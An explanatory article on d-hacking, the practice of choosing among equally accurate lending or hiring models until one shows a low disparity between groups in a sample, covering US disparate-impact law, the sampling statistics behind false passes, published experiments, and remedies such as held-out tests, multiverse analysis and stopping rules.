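# D-hacking: choosing among models until one passes a disparate-impact test

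## What a disparate-impact test measures and what d-hacking is

D-hacking, short for discrimination hacking, means choosing a model because it shows a low disparity between groups in one sample of data, when that low figure does not hold for the people the model will be used on. Lenders, employers and landlords use such models to sort applicants. A lender's model, for example, learns from past cases to predict who will repay a loan, and the lender approves the applicants whose predictions are good enough. In the United States, a business that uses a model this way can be liable for discrimination even if nobody there meant to treat any group worse, so it has reason to check the model for disparities before using it, and to want the check to find little disparity. *D-Hacking*, a June 2024 conference paper by Black, Gillis and Hall, gave the practice its name.

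### The three steps of a disparate-impact case

Disparate impact occurs when a rule that doesn't refer to a protected characteristic causes an unjustified difference in outcomes between protected groups. These groups are defined by race, sex and other characteristics listed in discrimination law. Disparate treatment, the other main kind of discrimination in US law, involves intent or the direct use of a protected characteristic. A bank that keeps sex out of its model may still produce a disparate impact, because other inputs, such as work history, can be correlated with sex.

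The Supreme Court founded the disparate-impact doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 employment case, and later cases developed it into a three-step test. The Department of Housing and Urban Development wrote the steps into a federal rule for housing (HUD, 2013). Suppose a bank uses a model that predicts default to screen 1,000 mortgage applications from men and 1,000 from women, and approves 600 of the men and 450 of the women.

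1. The plaintiff shows a disparity and ties it to the bank's practice. The approval counts do much of this work, though courts also want evidence that the gap is large enough to matter and unlikely to be chance.
2. The burden then moves to the bank, which must prove that the practice is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest. Employment lawyers call this business necessity. The bank would argue that lenders have to predict default and that its model predicts default well.
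3. The plaintiff can still win by proving that another practice would serve the same interest with a less discriminatory effect. If a second model predicts default just as well and approves men and women at closer rates, the quality of the first model no longer saves the bank. The second model is a less discriminatory alternative.

The example is a mortgage because federal law on other loans changed in 2026. Mortgages fall under the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 covers disparate impact. HUD (2023) recounted that decision when it restated the three steps. In January, HUD (2026) proposed to delete its rule and leave the test to the courts, which would not undo the 2015 decision. The rule was still in the federal code in late June (eCFR, *Discriminatory effect prohibited*).

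Credit cards, unsecured personal loans and most car loans fall under a different statute, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed every reference to disparate impact from its regulation under that Act, effective July 21, 2026. It is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the change on October 29 (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). State laws that recognise disparate impact are unchanged, and many mortgage lenders are as exposed as before (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement*, 2026).

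### Selection rates, gaps and ratios

A selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision, such as a loan or a job offer. In the example it is 60% for men and 45% for women. There are two common ways to compare the rates. Demographic disparity is the difference between them, here 60 − 45 = 15 percentage points. The alternative is to divide the lower rate by the higher, which gives 45 / 60 = 0.75. Fair-lending specialists call this ratio the adverse impact ratio, and Black and colleagues describe it as a standard measure for yes-or-no decisions. (For a quantity such as an interest rate, the traditional measure is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation.)

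Under the four-fifths rule, which comes from federal guidelines on hiring, enforcement agencies will generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). The bank's ratio of 0.75 fails this test. With the men's rate fixed at 60%, the women's rate would have to reach 48% to pass (48 / 60 = 0.80), which means 30 more approvals among 1,000 women. A fairly small change in the model's decisions, or in who happens to be in the test data, is enough to turn this fail into a pass.

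The gap and the ratio can rank two models differently. Approval rates of 90% and 75% differ by 15 points and give a ratio of 0.83, which passes. Rates of 10% and 5% differ by only 5 points but give a ratio of 0.50, which fails badly. To interpret a claim that a model has "low disparity", a reader therefore needs to know which measure it refers to and roughly what share of people the model approves overall.

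Courts and commentators regard the four-fifths rule as a rule of thumb, and the guidelines allow a smaller difference to count if it is statistically significant. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal employment discrimination statute. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) explains that the opinion does not amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims. By October the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had sent a proposal to rescind the guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Several courts have adopted the 80% line themselves, so it will probably remain in use even if the guidelines are rescinded.

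Both measures depend only on who gets approved, not on whether the approvals and refusals were correct. Many fairness measures in computer science do compare correctness across groups, such as how often the model refuses people in each group who would have repaid. Both measures are also computed on a sample. Before the bank uses its model, it can compute approval rates only on past applicants, but the disparity will affect people who apply later.

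### Many models with the same accuracy

The third step of a disparate-impact case matters because a prediction task usually has many models that are about equally accurate but decide differently about individuals and groups. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) named this phenomenon in *Model Multiplicity*. They treat models as equally accurate when their accuracy is indistinguishable for practical purposes, such as 97.8989% against 97.8990%.

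Every choice a developer makes in building a model, such as which inputs to use, which past cases to learn from or what type of model to fit, leads to a different model. Some of these choices are trivial, such as the seed, a setting that fixes the random numbers many training procedures start from. Studies collected by Black and colleagues found that a new seed, a tiny change in the training sample or even a different ordering of the same data can noticeably change a model's predictions about individuals. These changes sometimes cancel out across a group, but they can also add up and change the disparity while accuracy stays almost the same.

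It may seem odd that accuracy can stay put while approval rates shift by several points. Take the bank again. A second model approves 60 women whom the first model refused, of whom 30 would repay and 30 would default. It also refuses 60 men whom the first model approved, and again 30 of them would repay and 30 would default. Among the women, 30 wrong refusals disappear and 30 wrong approvals take their place. Among the men, 30 wrong approvals disappear and 30 wrong refusals take their place. The total number of errors is the same, and so are the number of loans and the number of bad loans:

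| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Men approved | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 540 of 1,000 (54%) |
| Women approved | 450 of 1,000 (45%) | 510 of 1,000 (51%) |
| Demographic disparity | 15 points | 3 points |
| Ratio | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Change in total errors | – | none |

The numbers are invented and tidier than real ones, but the mechanism is general. Models with similar accuracy tend to disagree about borderline applicants, whose outcomes are hard to predict. Among these applicants, two models can make the same number of errors but on different people. Better technology does not remove the disagreement. Black, Raghavan and Barocas show that multiplicity is closely tied to variance, the sensitivity of a model to chance differences in its training. Developers often gain accuracy by using more flexible models, which tend to have more variance. Accurate models would have to converge only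 near the theoretical limit of predictability, and most real models are far from that limit.

This is mostly good for fairness. If the second model exists, the bank can cut its disparity from 15 points to 3 without giving up anything it cares about. Work by Rodolfa and colleagues, which the 2022 paper cites, found such room for improvement in criminal justice, housing and education. The 60 men who lose their approvals might object, but the legal scholar Pauline Kim has argued that nobody is entitled to have a lender or employer choose one model over an equally accurate one. Black, Raghavan and Barocas conclude that a lender runs a legal risk if it passes over the least discriminatory of its equally accurate models. They based that conclusion on official commentary to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed that commentary this year, but the third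 step under the Fair Housing Act supports the same reasoning for mortgages.

### What counts as d-hacking

A lender can lawfully train many models, discard the inaccurate ones, and keep the one with the lowest disparity. But the lender sees only the disparity in its sample. Black and colleagues define d-hacking as a scenario in which "the selection of models based on favorable fairness metrics within specific samples" leads to fairness results that mislead or do not generalise.

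The name d-hacking comes from p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one yields a statistically significant result. Meding and Hagendorff (2023), in *Fairness Hacking*, explain p-hacking with a study of blood pressure. By convention, a researcher accepts that a variable affects blood pressure if a result at least as strong as the one observed would occur less than 5% of the time when the variable had no effect. A 5% error rate is tolerable for one test, but if the researcher tests 20 independent variables, none of which has an effect, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If a paper reports that variable and omits the other 19, the chance result will look like a discovery.

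In d-hacking, a developer tries many models instead of many variables. Each model's measured disparity depends partly on the model and partly on who happened to be in the sample, so a developer who keeps the model with the lowest figure is likely to keep one whose figure is low partly by chance. D-hacking therefore hides a real difference, whereas p-hacking in science typically produces one that doesn't exist. The consequences also go beyond a misleading paper, because the lender uses the chosen model on real applicants.

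D-hacking can be accidental, as when a developer who sincerely wants a fairer model tries a few hundred versions, keeps the best and reports its score without checking whether the score depends on the sample. Black and colleagues describe a deliberate case, in which a firm that does not want to pay for a proper search, or will not give up any accuracy for fairness, reports the result from the one split of its data on which its preferred model looks good. A firm could also choose test data from a place or period where the model does well. Intent affects how much the firm is to blame, but applicants face the same model either way, and an outsider who sees only the reported figure usually cannot tell whether the d-hacking was deliberate.

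The idea is older than the 2024 paper. In January 2022, Columbia University's Data Science Institute advertised a student research project on "d-hacking", with the law professor Talia Gillis as adviser. The advertisement compared d-hacking with p-hacking and explained that a developer can overfit a fairness measure to a sample. The project was to test the idea by simulation. The hypothesis was that the search would increase discrimination, because the model with the best score in the sample might be worse than the alternatives outside it. This goes further than claiming that the reported figures make a model look fairer than it is, since a model with an inflated score can still be a modest improvement on the one it replaces.

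The third step of a disparate-impact case encourages a search among equally accurate models for the least discriminatory one, and some scholars would like the law to require it. Such a search is therefore not necessarily d-hacking, though the abstract of the 2024 paper can be read that way because it likens p-hacking to "systematically selecting among numerous models to find the least discriminatory one". The paper endorses taking advantage of multiplicity before it warns of the risk, and Black was the first author of the 2022 paper that urged developers to do so.

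A search counts as d-hacking when the chosen model's disparate-impact score does not hold up on new data. Suppose two banks each train 200 models and keep one that approved 54% of men and 51% of women in the test data. Over the next year, the first bank's model approves men and women at about those rates. The second bank's model approves 58% of men and 44% of women, a ratio of 0.76, which is hardly better than the 0.75 it was meant to improve. Both banks searched in the same way, but only the second has d-hacked, quite possibly without knowing it. A long list of rejected candidates is therefore a reason to check the chosen model's score on other data, but it does not show that the score is false.

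D-hacking is an instance of Goodhart's law, although the 2024 paper does not use the name. The law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target. If a bank trains one model and then measures its disparity on a fair sample of new cases, the result may be wrong, but it is not especially likely to be wrong in the bank's favour. If the bank uses the same measurement to choose among several models, it is more likely to keep one whose disparity was underestimated by chance. The chosen model's measured disparity therefore tends to understate its disparity among future applicants.

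Two related terms describe different problems from d-hacking. Meding and Hagendorff use "fairness hacking" to mean switching to a more flattering fairness metric, or adding and dropping the attributes examined, and then reporting only the favourable results. Each reported number may still be reproducible. "Fairness gerrymandering", which they trace to a 2018 paper by Kearns and colleagues, refers to a model that is fair to each group but unfair to their intersections. For example, if four subgroups are the same size, a lender that approves 70% of Black men and white women but 30% of Black women and white men approves exactly 50% of each sex and each race.

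## How choosing the lowest measured disparity produces a false pass

A model's measured disparity is its true disparity, meaning the gap among all the people it will decide on, plus sampling error, which depends on who happened to be in the test data. The standard error is the typical size of the sampling error. If a model's true selection rates for two groups are p₁ and p₂, and the test data contain n₁ and n₂ people from those groups, the standard error of the gap is

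√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Suppose the bank's model would approve 60% of men and 45% of women among all future applicants, a true gap of 15 percentage points, and the bank tests it on 300 men and 300 women. The standard error of the measured gap is √(0.24/300 + 0.2475/300), or about 4 points. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) proves that in large samples the measured gap follows a bell curve centred on the true gap. About 95% of such tests would therefore show a gap between 7 and 23 points.

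With a true ratio of 0.75, this model should fail the four-fifths rule, but it will pass by luck in about one test in five. Suppose the bank trains ten models, all with the same true rates, and tests each on a different sample of 600 people. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about nine in ten. The bank can then report a passing score for a model that is no fairer than the other nine.

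The selection effect is the amount by which the best of several noisy measurements overstates how good the chosen item is. In this example, every model has a true gap of 15 points, but the lowest of ten measured gaps averages about 9 points, and the lowest of 100 about 5.

Larger samples make false passes much rarer. With 3,000 people per group, a single test passes by luck about once in 200 times, and at least one of ten tests passes about once in 20. But the total sample size matters less than the size of the smaller group. If the bank's 600 test cases were 550 men and 50 women, the standard error would be 7 points instead of 4. Ferrara and colleagues object to fixed fairness thresholds because such thresholds treat a group of ten people the same as a group of 10,000.

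The nine-in-ten figure assumes a new sample for every model. Developers often score all their models on the same test data, as *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) did in a search for models that were both accurate and fair. If the test data happen to include unusually creditworthy women, every model will look fairer than it is, so the models share part of their error. This weakens the selection effect, because the bank can only exploit errors that differ between models. If the ten models made identical decisions, the chance of a false pass would stay at one in five. If half of the variance of the error were shared, the chance that at least one model passes would be about six in ten. However, comparing the models with each other won't reveal the shared error, because it shifts all their scores together.

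### How much of the apparent gain is real

In the example so far, the models had the same true disparity and the gain from choosing was pure luck. Real models differ, which is why it is worth searching among them. Let τ be the standard deviation of the true disparities among the candidate models, and σ the standard error of the test. Measured disparities then have a variance of τ² + σ², of which only τ² comes from real differences. If both kinds of variation follow bell curves and the errors are independent, the share of a model's measured advantage over the average candidate that is real will, on average, be

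τ² / (τ² + σ²)

With τ = 2 points and σ = 4 points, the share is 4/20, or one fifth. A model that measures 10 points better than the average candidate is probably only about 2 points better. With 3,000 people per group, σ falls to about 1.3 points and the real share rises to about 70%. The table shows what this means for a bank that keeps the best of ten models, when the average candidate has a true gap of 15 points:

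| | 300 people per group | 3,000 people per group |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the test | 4 points | 1.3 points |
| Real share of the measured gain | 20% | 71% |
| Measured disparity of the chosen model | about 8 points | about 11 points |
| Expected true disparity of the chosen model | about 14 points | about 12 points |

The bank with the smaller test reports the better figure and ends up with the worse model.

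In this calculation the chosen model is still slightly fairer than the average candidate. The search would increase discrimination, as the Columbia project of 2022 expected, only if another factor were involved. One possibility is that the measured gap varies more for some types of model than for others. If a bank compares a type whose measured gap is always near 12 points with one whose gap averages 15 but varies widely, it may well choose the second because of a single low measurement.

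A τ of 2 points is realistic for small datasets. In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly drew 3,000 people from public data on income, employment and mortgages, and trained thousands of models on random parts of each draw. They measured each model's disparity between white and non-white people on the full dataset. The standard deviation of this disparity across models ranged from 1.0 to 5.2 points, depending on the data and the type of model, and from 1.9 to 6.7 points when they used Fairlearn, a software package that trains models to have smaller disparities.

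Lenders may have hundreds of thousands or millions of records, and Hays and colleagues expect models trained on more data to differ less from one another. A large lender would then have a smaller σ but also a smaller τ, so it can't assume that nearly all of its measured gain is real.

### Fairness overfitting

A measured disparity can also be too low because the model overfits its training data. An overfitted model learns the quirks of the cases it was trained on and is less accurate on new ones. A model trained to reduce disparity can likewise close the gap among the people in the training data without closing it for anyone else.

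Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, proved an upper limit on the average size of the difference between a model's disparity in the population and its disparity in the training data. For n training cases divided equally between two groups, the limit is roughly √(8I/n), where I is the mutual information between the model and the training data. It measures how much the model depends on the particular people it was trained on. A training procedure that produced the same model from any sample would have I = 0 and could not overfit.

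The limit therefore falls as the training data grow, and rises as the model depends more on its sample or when one group is much smaller than the other. The group sizes enter the full formula through 1/(n₀ + 2) + 1/(n₁ + 2), which resembles the standard-error formula and likewise depends mostly on the smaller group.

Their experiments used neural networks and COMPAS, a dataset of criminal records for predicting reoffending. Ordinary training and three fairness methods all overfitted, especially with few training cases. Some of the fairness methods overfitted more, sometimes with twice the error of ordinary training. A developer who uses such a method may therefore have more reason to distrust the training figure than one who uses ordinary training.

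Laakom and colleagues also tried drawing half of every training batch from each group. This lowered the disparity on unseen COMPAS data for every method they tested. With 2,500 training cases, the gap between men and women fell from 2.6 points to 0.3 for one method, but only from 13.6 to 12.6 for another. The theory concerns the difference between training and test figures, so these reductions in disparity itself support it only indirectly.

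The theorem is about the data used to train a model, whereas d-hacking often involves the data used to choose one. The same reasoning applies because a bank that chooses by test score makes a choice that depends on who was in the test. Choosing one of k models can reveal at most log k units of information about the test data, so the possible overstatement grows slowly with the number of candidates. Zamani, Sadeghi and Skoglund (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints*, analysed developers who repeatedly look at the same data as they adjust the model or decide when to stop. The total information gained from these looks limits how far off the final figures can be. They also point out that restricting what a model reveals about group membership does not by itself guarantee that its measured disparity will hold in the population.

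If a decision rule can be as complicated as we like, high accuracy and low disparity on existing data don't show that it will do well on new applicants. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, showed that as long as no two applicants are identical, some rule has perfect accuracy on one dataset and zero disparity on another. Such a rule could approve only the past applicants who repaid, and approve every applicant in the newer data. No lender would want this rule, but Laufer and colleagues see no clear line between it and ordinary models. A standard nearest-neighbour model, which copies the outcome of the most similar past case, is also perfectly accurate on its own training data.

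### The 2024 experiments

Black and colleagues looked for d-hacking in two public datasets: 2,754 mortgage applications from Boston, and German Credit, a standard set of 1,000 borrowers. They used Fairlearn to train four common types of model to reduce the disparity between men and women. For each type, they randomly split the data ten times, with 80% for training and 20% for testing, and trained a new model on each split. They then found the type with the highest average disparity and looked at the split on which its disparity was lowest. In both datasets this type was logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs to get a probability.

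| Disparity in percentage points | Mortgages, average of ten splits | Mortgages, selected split | German Credit, average of ten splits | German Credit, selected split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 10.61 | 12.79 | 8.92 | 6.27 |
| Logistic regression | 20.08 | 6.74 | 9.22 | 0.80 |
| Random forest | 9.47 | 10.92 | 8.59 | 3.59 |
| Support vector machine (SVM) | 9.01 | 8.40 | 8.13 | 5.01 |

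On the mortgage data, logistic regression is on average about twice as unfair as any other model type, yet it is the fairest on the selected split. A developer who tested the four types on that split alone and chose the fairest would have picked the type that is least fair on average.

In two further experiments, the model with the highest average disparity also had the lowest disparity on one split. Among four neural networks on the mortgage data, that model averaged 10.78 points but had 0.69 on that split. On German Credit, the worst network averaged 9.39 points and had 0.40 on one split. Black and colleagues also tried a method by Kearns and colleagues that trains models to be fair to subgroups, such as women of one race. Over five splits of German Credit, logistic regression again had the highest average disparity, 9.85 points, but had the lowest on one split, at less than 1 point.

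The German Credit result gives little reason to think that logistic regression really is the least fair model type. Each test set had only 200 people. If half were women and a model approved 70% of each sex, the standard error of the gap in approval rates would be 6.5 points, and groups of unequal size would make it larger. The average gaps for the four types differ by at most 1.1 points. If all four were equally fair, each would come out best on two or three of the ten splits. The averages may also be inflated. Fairlearn's usual measure ignores which group is ahead. If Black and colleagues used it, a model with no true gap would still average about 5 points on tests this small.

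The mortgage result is harder to explain by chance in the test data. With about 551 people in each test set, divided equally between men and women, the standard error of the disparity could be at most 4.3 points. Logistic regression's disparity in the selected split was 13.3 points below its average. Each split also produced a new model, so part of the drop was probably real, and the model from the selected split may have been fairer than the other nine. Black and colleagues did not test that model on fresh data, so its true disparity is unknown. The plan that Columbia's Data Science Institute advertised in 2022 did include such a test, on either held-out data or a similar dataset.

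Ten splits are also few, and they overlap because they all reuse the same people. Black and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the disparities, though they recommend that developers use them. This omission is common in the field. In September 2026, Panero, Wit and Scutari wrote in *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models* that researchers still rarely quantify the uncertainty of fairness assessments and mostly look for a single model with a good balance of accuracy and fairness.

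The models also differed in accuracy. On the selected German Credit split, accuracy ranged from 68.5% for the decision tree to 74.5% for the SVM, with logistic regression at 69.5%. A lender who chose logistic regression because it looked fairest would have given up 5 percentage points of accuracy relative to the SVM, and few lenders would treat the two as interchangeable. The mortgage models were closer, at 91.1% to 93.7%.

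The experiments show that d-hacking is possible with ordinary software and data. They are not evidence that any firm has done it, and they can't show how common it is because Black and colleagues picked the split that best illustrated the problem.

### When the applicants change

Everything up to this point assumes that the test data come from the population on which the lender will use the model. Often the two populations differ, which is called distribution shift. The proportions of men and women, the default rate, or the typical income of applicants may change. The relationship between income and default may also change, so that income no longer helps predict default. These changes can happen when a lender expands to a new region or keeps the same model for several years.

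Black and colleagues tested this in two settings. They trained and tested mortgage models on Suffolk County, which includes Boston, and then applied them to a more rural part of the Boston area. They also trained models to predict income in California and applied them in Tennessee.

| Disparity in percentage points | Suffolk County | More rural area | California | Tennessee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
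| Decision tree | 6.81 | 12.07 | 7.83 | 10.22 |
| Logistic regression | 8.69 | 30.63 | 3.52 | 9.66 |
| Random forest | 1.02 | 5.94 | 8.81 | 12.74 |
| SVM | 1.12 | 2.68 | 3.26 | 11.48 |

Disparity rose in all eight comparisons. In Suffolk County, random forest had the lowest measured disparity, a tenth of a point below the SVM's, and the two models were equally accurate. A lender that chose random forest for that difference would have had a disparity of 5.94 points in the rural area, more than double the SVM's 2.68. A lender relying on the California results would have chosen the SVM, which had only the third-lowest disparity in Tennessee.

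The Suffolk figures come from part of an already small dataset, so a difference of 0.1 points means almost nothing. The income experiment used nearly 10,000 people for the California test and about 3,400 for the Tennessee test. If men and women were equally represented, the standard error of the change between the states would be about 2 points at most. The SVM's rise of 8 points is too large to be sampling error, but the order of the four models in either state is less certain.

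More test data from Suffolk County would not have prevented the mistake, because it would only have measured the disparity there more precisely. Watching the model's accuracy would not have helped either, because logistic regression's accuracy rose from 81.9% in Suffolk County to 91.8% in the rural area while its disparity more than tripled.

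## How to tell a real reduction in disparity from a lucky one

The simplest way to check whether a low disparity was luck is to measure the chosen model's disparity again on held-out data, which nobody used to train the models or to choose between them. Laufer and colleagues did this with two public datasets. German Credit covers 1,000 borrowers. Adult contains 32,561 American census records from 1994, which researchers use to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year.

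The researchers split each dataset into three parts. For each row of the table below, they trained 10,000 models on the first part, either drawing a new random sample of the training cases for each model or changing only the seed. They then picked 100 of these models at random and kept the one with the smallest gap between men and women on the second part (the evaluation set). They measured that model on the third part (the test set) and compared it with the average of the 100 candidates. They repeated this search 2,000 times.

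| | Adult: change in disparity on the test set, in points | Adult: how often the chosen model was the best of the 100 on the test set | German Credit: change in disparity on the test set, in points | German Credit: how often the chosen model was the best of the 100 on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, new samples | −4.53 | 73% | −0.19 | 1.05% |
| Logistic regression, new samples | −1.70 | 64% | −1.36 | 1.75% |
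| Random forest, new samples | −0.96 | 37% | −0.61 | 1.25% |
| Random forest, new seeds | −0.58 | 30% | +0.15 | 0.40% |

On Adult, every search lowered disparity on new data, and the reductions were statistically significant. On German Credit, none of the changes was significant, and the chosen model was the best on the test set about 1% of the time, as often as if a developer had picked one of the 100 at random. The evaluation set alone would have shown a reduction on both datasets, because the lowest of 100 figures is always below their average. Whether the search finds a real reduction therefore depends on the data. German Credit is much smaller than Adult, and its models had very little disparity to begin with.

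The significance test accounts for luck in which models came up but not in who was in the data, because all 2,000 repeats used the same evaluation and test sets. This matters little for the 4.5-point reduction for decision trees, but it makes the 0.6-point reduction less certain.

Some of the reductions also made the model less useful to the firm. Laufer and colleagues measured usefulness as the share of good candidates a model accepts minus a weighted share of the bad ones. This score fell significantly for logistic regression on the Adult dataset and rose for random forests. The search selected models only for low disparity, so a bank that wants to keep its accuracy has to discard the inaccurate models first.

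Even the successful searches often missed the best model. With random forests on the Adult dataset, at least one of the 99 rejected models did better on the test set than the chosen one in more than 60% of searches. Laufer and colleagues therefore argue against some scholars' suggestion that firms be punished for rejecting a model that later turns out to be less discriminatory.

A held-out test removes the selection effect but not the sampling error. The bank that tested ten models on 300 people per group kept the best one, which had a measured gap of 8 points but a true gap of about 14. A new test of the same size would usually show a gap between 6 and 22 points. The bank can also run this test only once. If it dislikes the result and goes back to its other candidates, the held-out data become a second evaluation set.

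The bank can measure the change in the gap more precisely, without collecting more data, by testing its old and new models on the same people. The change then depends only on the applicants on whom the models disagree. If they disagree on 10% of each group, the standard error of the change is about 2.6 points with 300 people per group, compared with 5.7 points if the bank tests each model on different people. Testing both models on the same 3,000 people per group lowers the standard error to 0.8 points, enough to confirm a reduction of 3 points.

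### Repeated splits, intervals and steadier models

Black and colleagues recommend that developers, at a minimum, check fairness in the same ways they already check accuracy. One way is cross-validation, in which a developer divides the data into several parts, tests a model on each part after training it on the others, and averages the results. This is a good defence against a single lucky split, such as the one in the mortgage experiment that made logistic regression look better than it was.

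A cross-validated average describes a way of building models, but the lender will use one particular model, which may be better or worse than the average. A developer who compares dozens of model types by these averages can still pick a lucky one, although averages vary less than single scores.

The second check is a confidence interval. A 95% interval should contain the true disparity in 95% of samples, and a wide one is a sign that the test was too small. But the usual formula is valid only if nobody chose the model for its score. Suppose ten models have the same true gap and the bank tests each on a different sample. The interval around the lowest figure will miss the true gap about 22% of the time instead of 5%. With 100 models, it will miss about 92% of the time. Statisticians have developed corrections, several of which Hays and colleagues cite, but a developer can apply them only after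 disclosing how many models were considered.

Black and colleagues also suggest making the models more stable, for example by using an ensemble, which combines the predictions of many models trained slightly differently so that the result depends less on any one seed or sample. Researchers designed these methods to stabilize predictions about individuals, and how much they stabilize disparity is uncertain. An ensemble can still be consistently unfair. Ensembling also conflicts with the search for less discriminatory models, because it averages away the differences between models that the search relies on.

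Other training methods aim to keep disparity low when the applicant population changes. Some need a complete causal model of the data, and some need data from the new population. Others guard against so many possible changes that they lose a lot of accuracy. Black and colleagues cite a study by Giguere and colleagues in which common fairness software, and even methods designed for such changes, mostly failed to stay as fair after the population changed. A lender that uses one of these methods still needs to test the result.

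### Records, test plans and outside tests

A firm that wants a flattering number could still run all of these checks and report only the best result. Black and colleagues borrow two remedies for p-hacking to address this. Firms could be required to record every analysis they ran before choosing a model, and to keep exploratory work separate from the final test. They could also register in advance how they will test for discrimination.

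A log gives an outsider the number of candidate models, which they need to judge how much of a low figure could be luck. It doesn't show the true disparity, and it depends on the firm's honesty about runs that nobody else saw. Registration prevents a firm from changing the metric or the test data after seeing the results. It works best in an experiment, where the data don't exist yet. A lender usually has its past applications and could look at them before registering the plan. Black and colleagues acknowledge that registration has important limitations outside experiments.

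Another approach is to let someone else choose the test data. Many firms buy their models from a vendor whose customers have very different applicants. Black and colleagues propose that vendors supply a tool that lets non-expert customers test the model on their own data. This would detect distribution shift that the vendor's own test could not. Customers can compare selection rates without waiting to find out who repaid, but they need to know which group each applicant belongs to. Customers with few applicants will learn little because their samples are small.

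A regulator could also run the test. In the "discrimination stress test" that Black and colleagues describe, the regulator applies a lender's model to a hypothetical population that the lender has not seen, so the lender can't tune the model to it. Bank regulators similarly test a bank's finances against scenarios the bank does not know in advance. If the hypothetical population differs from the lender's real applicants, however, a model that passes may still have a large disparity among those applicants.

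A hidden test set also becomes less reliable with repeated use. Black and colleagues cite work showing that large numbers of models have overfitted to test sets their developers could not see. If a bank may submit ten versions and use whichever passes, it can again end up with a model that passed only because the sample happened to favour it, even though the bank never saw the sample. Black and colleagues recommend that the regulator update the hidden data regularly or keep a group of test sets.

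### Reporting all the design choices at once

A log records only what a firm happened to try. In *One Model Many Scores* (2024), Simson, Pfisterer and Kern propose that developers list the reasonable choices at each step, build a model for every combination, and publish all the scores. They call this a multiverse analysis, after a method that psychologists introduced in response to failed replications.

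Their example was a model that predicts which low-income Americans have public health insurance. Nine design decisions, such as whether to group ages into bands and which type of model to use, gave 61,440 combinations. Three more decisions, about evaluation, gave 28 ways to score each model: whether to compare every racial group or only the majority with everyone else, whether to leave out some groups, and whether to test on everyone or on a subset such as residents of Los Angeles.

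They measured unfairness by how much the model's error rates differ between racial groups, on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1. For 94.51% of the models, changing only the evaluation could move the score by at least 0.9. One fairly typical model scored 0.64 on the full test data with every group compared separately, but could score close to 0 under a different evaluation. None of this required switching to another fairness metric, which is the kind of fairness hacking that Meding and Hagendorff describe.

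The 94.51% figure probably overstates the problem for a test that compares the selection rates of two large groups. When Simson and colleagues compared every racial group, the score was the largest difference between any two groups, and the smallest group made up about 0.01% of the data. A few people in a group that small can push the score to 1, and leaving them out can lower it again.

Two choices together accounted for about 77% of the variance in fairness between designs: whether the developers balanced the training and test data by outcome or race when they split them, and which cutoff they used to turn predictions into decisions. Simson and colleagues found almost the same ranking of the important decisions from a random 1% of the combinations, so a developer could learn most of this from about 600 models. Scoring one finished model in all 28 ways requires no retraining.

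A reader of the full results can see whether a low disparity appears under most evaluations or only under one. But a multiverse also gives developers many candidates for d-hacking, and Simson and colleagues warn them not to simply pick the combination with the best score. The developer also decides which choices to include, and a reader cannot use the results to detect an error that all the scores share.

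### When to stop searching

A firm can always train another model, and critics of mandatory searches complain that nobody has set a limit on them. Hays and colleagues propose a stopping rule in which the firm first decides how large a reduction in disparity would justify the cost of training one more model. It then trains models one at a time by a fixed random procedure and stops when the expected reduction from the next one is provably below that amount.

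Let u be the lowest disparity measured so far, t the number of models trained, and δ the risk of error the firm will accept. The rule's upper limit on the expected reduction is

u × [1 − ((t − 1)/δ + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))]

The first factor is the largest possible improvement, since disparity cannot fall below zero. The part in square brackets is an upper limit on the chance that the next model beats the current best. The table gives the result for u = 10 points and δ = 0.05, as if the best score stayed at 10 throughout:

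| Models trained | Limit on the chance that the next model is better | Limit on the expected reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 41% | 4.1 points |
| 61 | 11% | 1.1 points |
| 101 | 7.3% | 0.7 points |
| 1,001 | 1.0% | 0.1 points |

Before anyone sees the results, the chance that the 62nd model beats the first 61 is only 1 in 62, or 1.6%. The limit is higher because the firm watches the scores during the search and may stop at any time, so it needs a limit with a 95% probability of holding throughout the search.

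The proof amounts to an imaginary betting game. Before each training run, a gambler bets everything that the new model will not be in some fixed top share θ, such as the best 10%, of all the models the procedure could produce. A win at fair odds multiplies the stake by 1/(1 − θ), and a loss wipes it out. A stake of 1 therefore grows to 1/(1 − θ)^t after t straight wins.

Now let the gambler spread the stake evenly over all values of θ from 0 to 1. If p is the share of possible models that would beat the current best, only the bets with θ below p survive. Adding them up gives

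((1 − p)^(−(t − 1)) − 1)/(t − 1)

In a fair game, the chance of ever multiplying the original stake by 1/δ is at most δ. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, this sum never reaches 1/δ. Setting the sum equal to 1/δ and solving for p gives the expression in square brackets.

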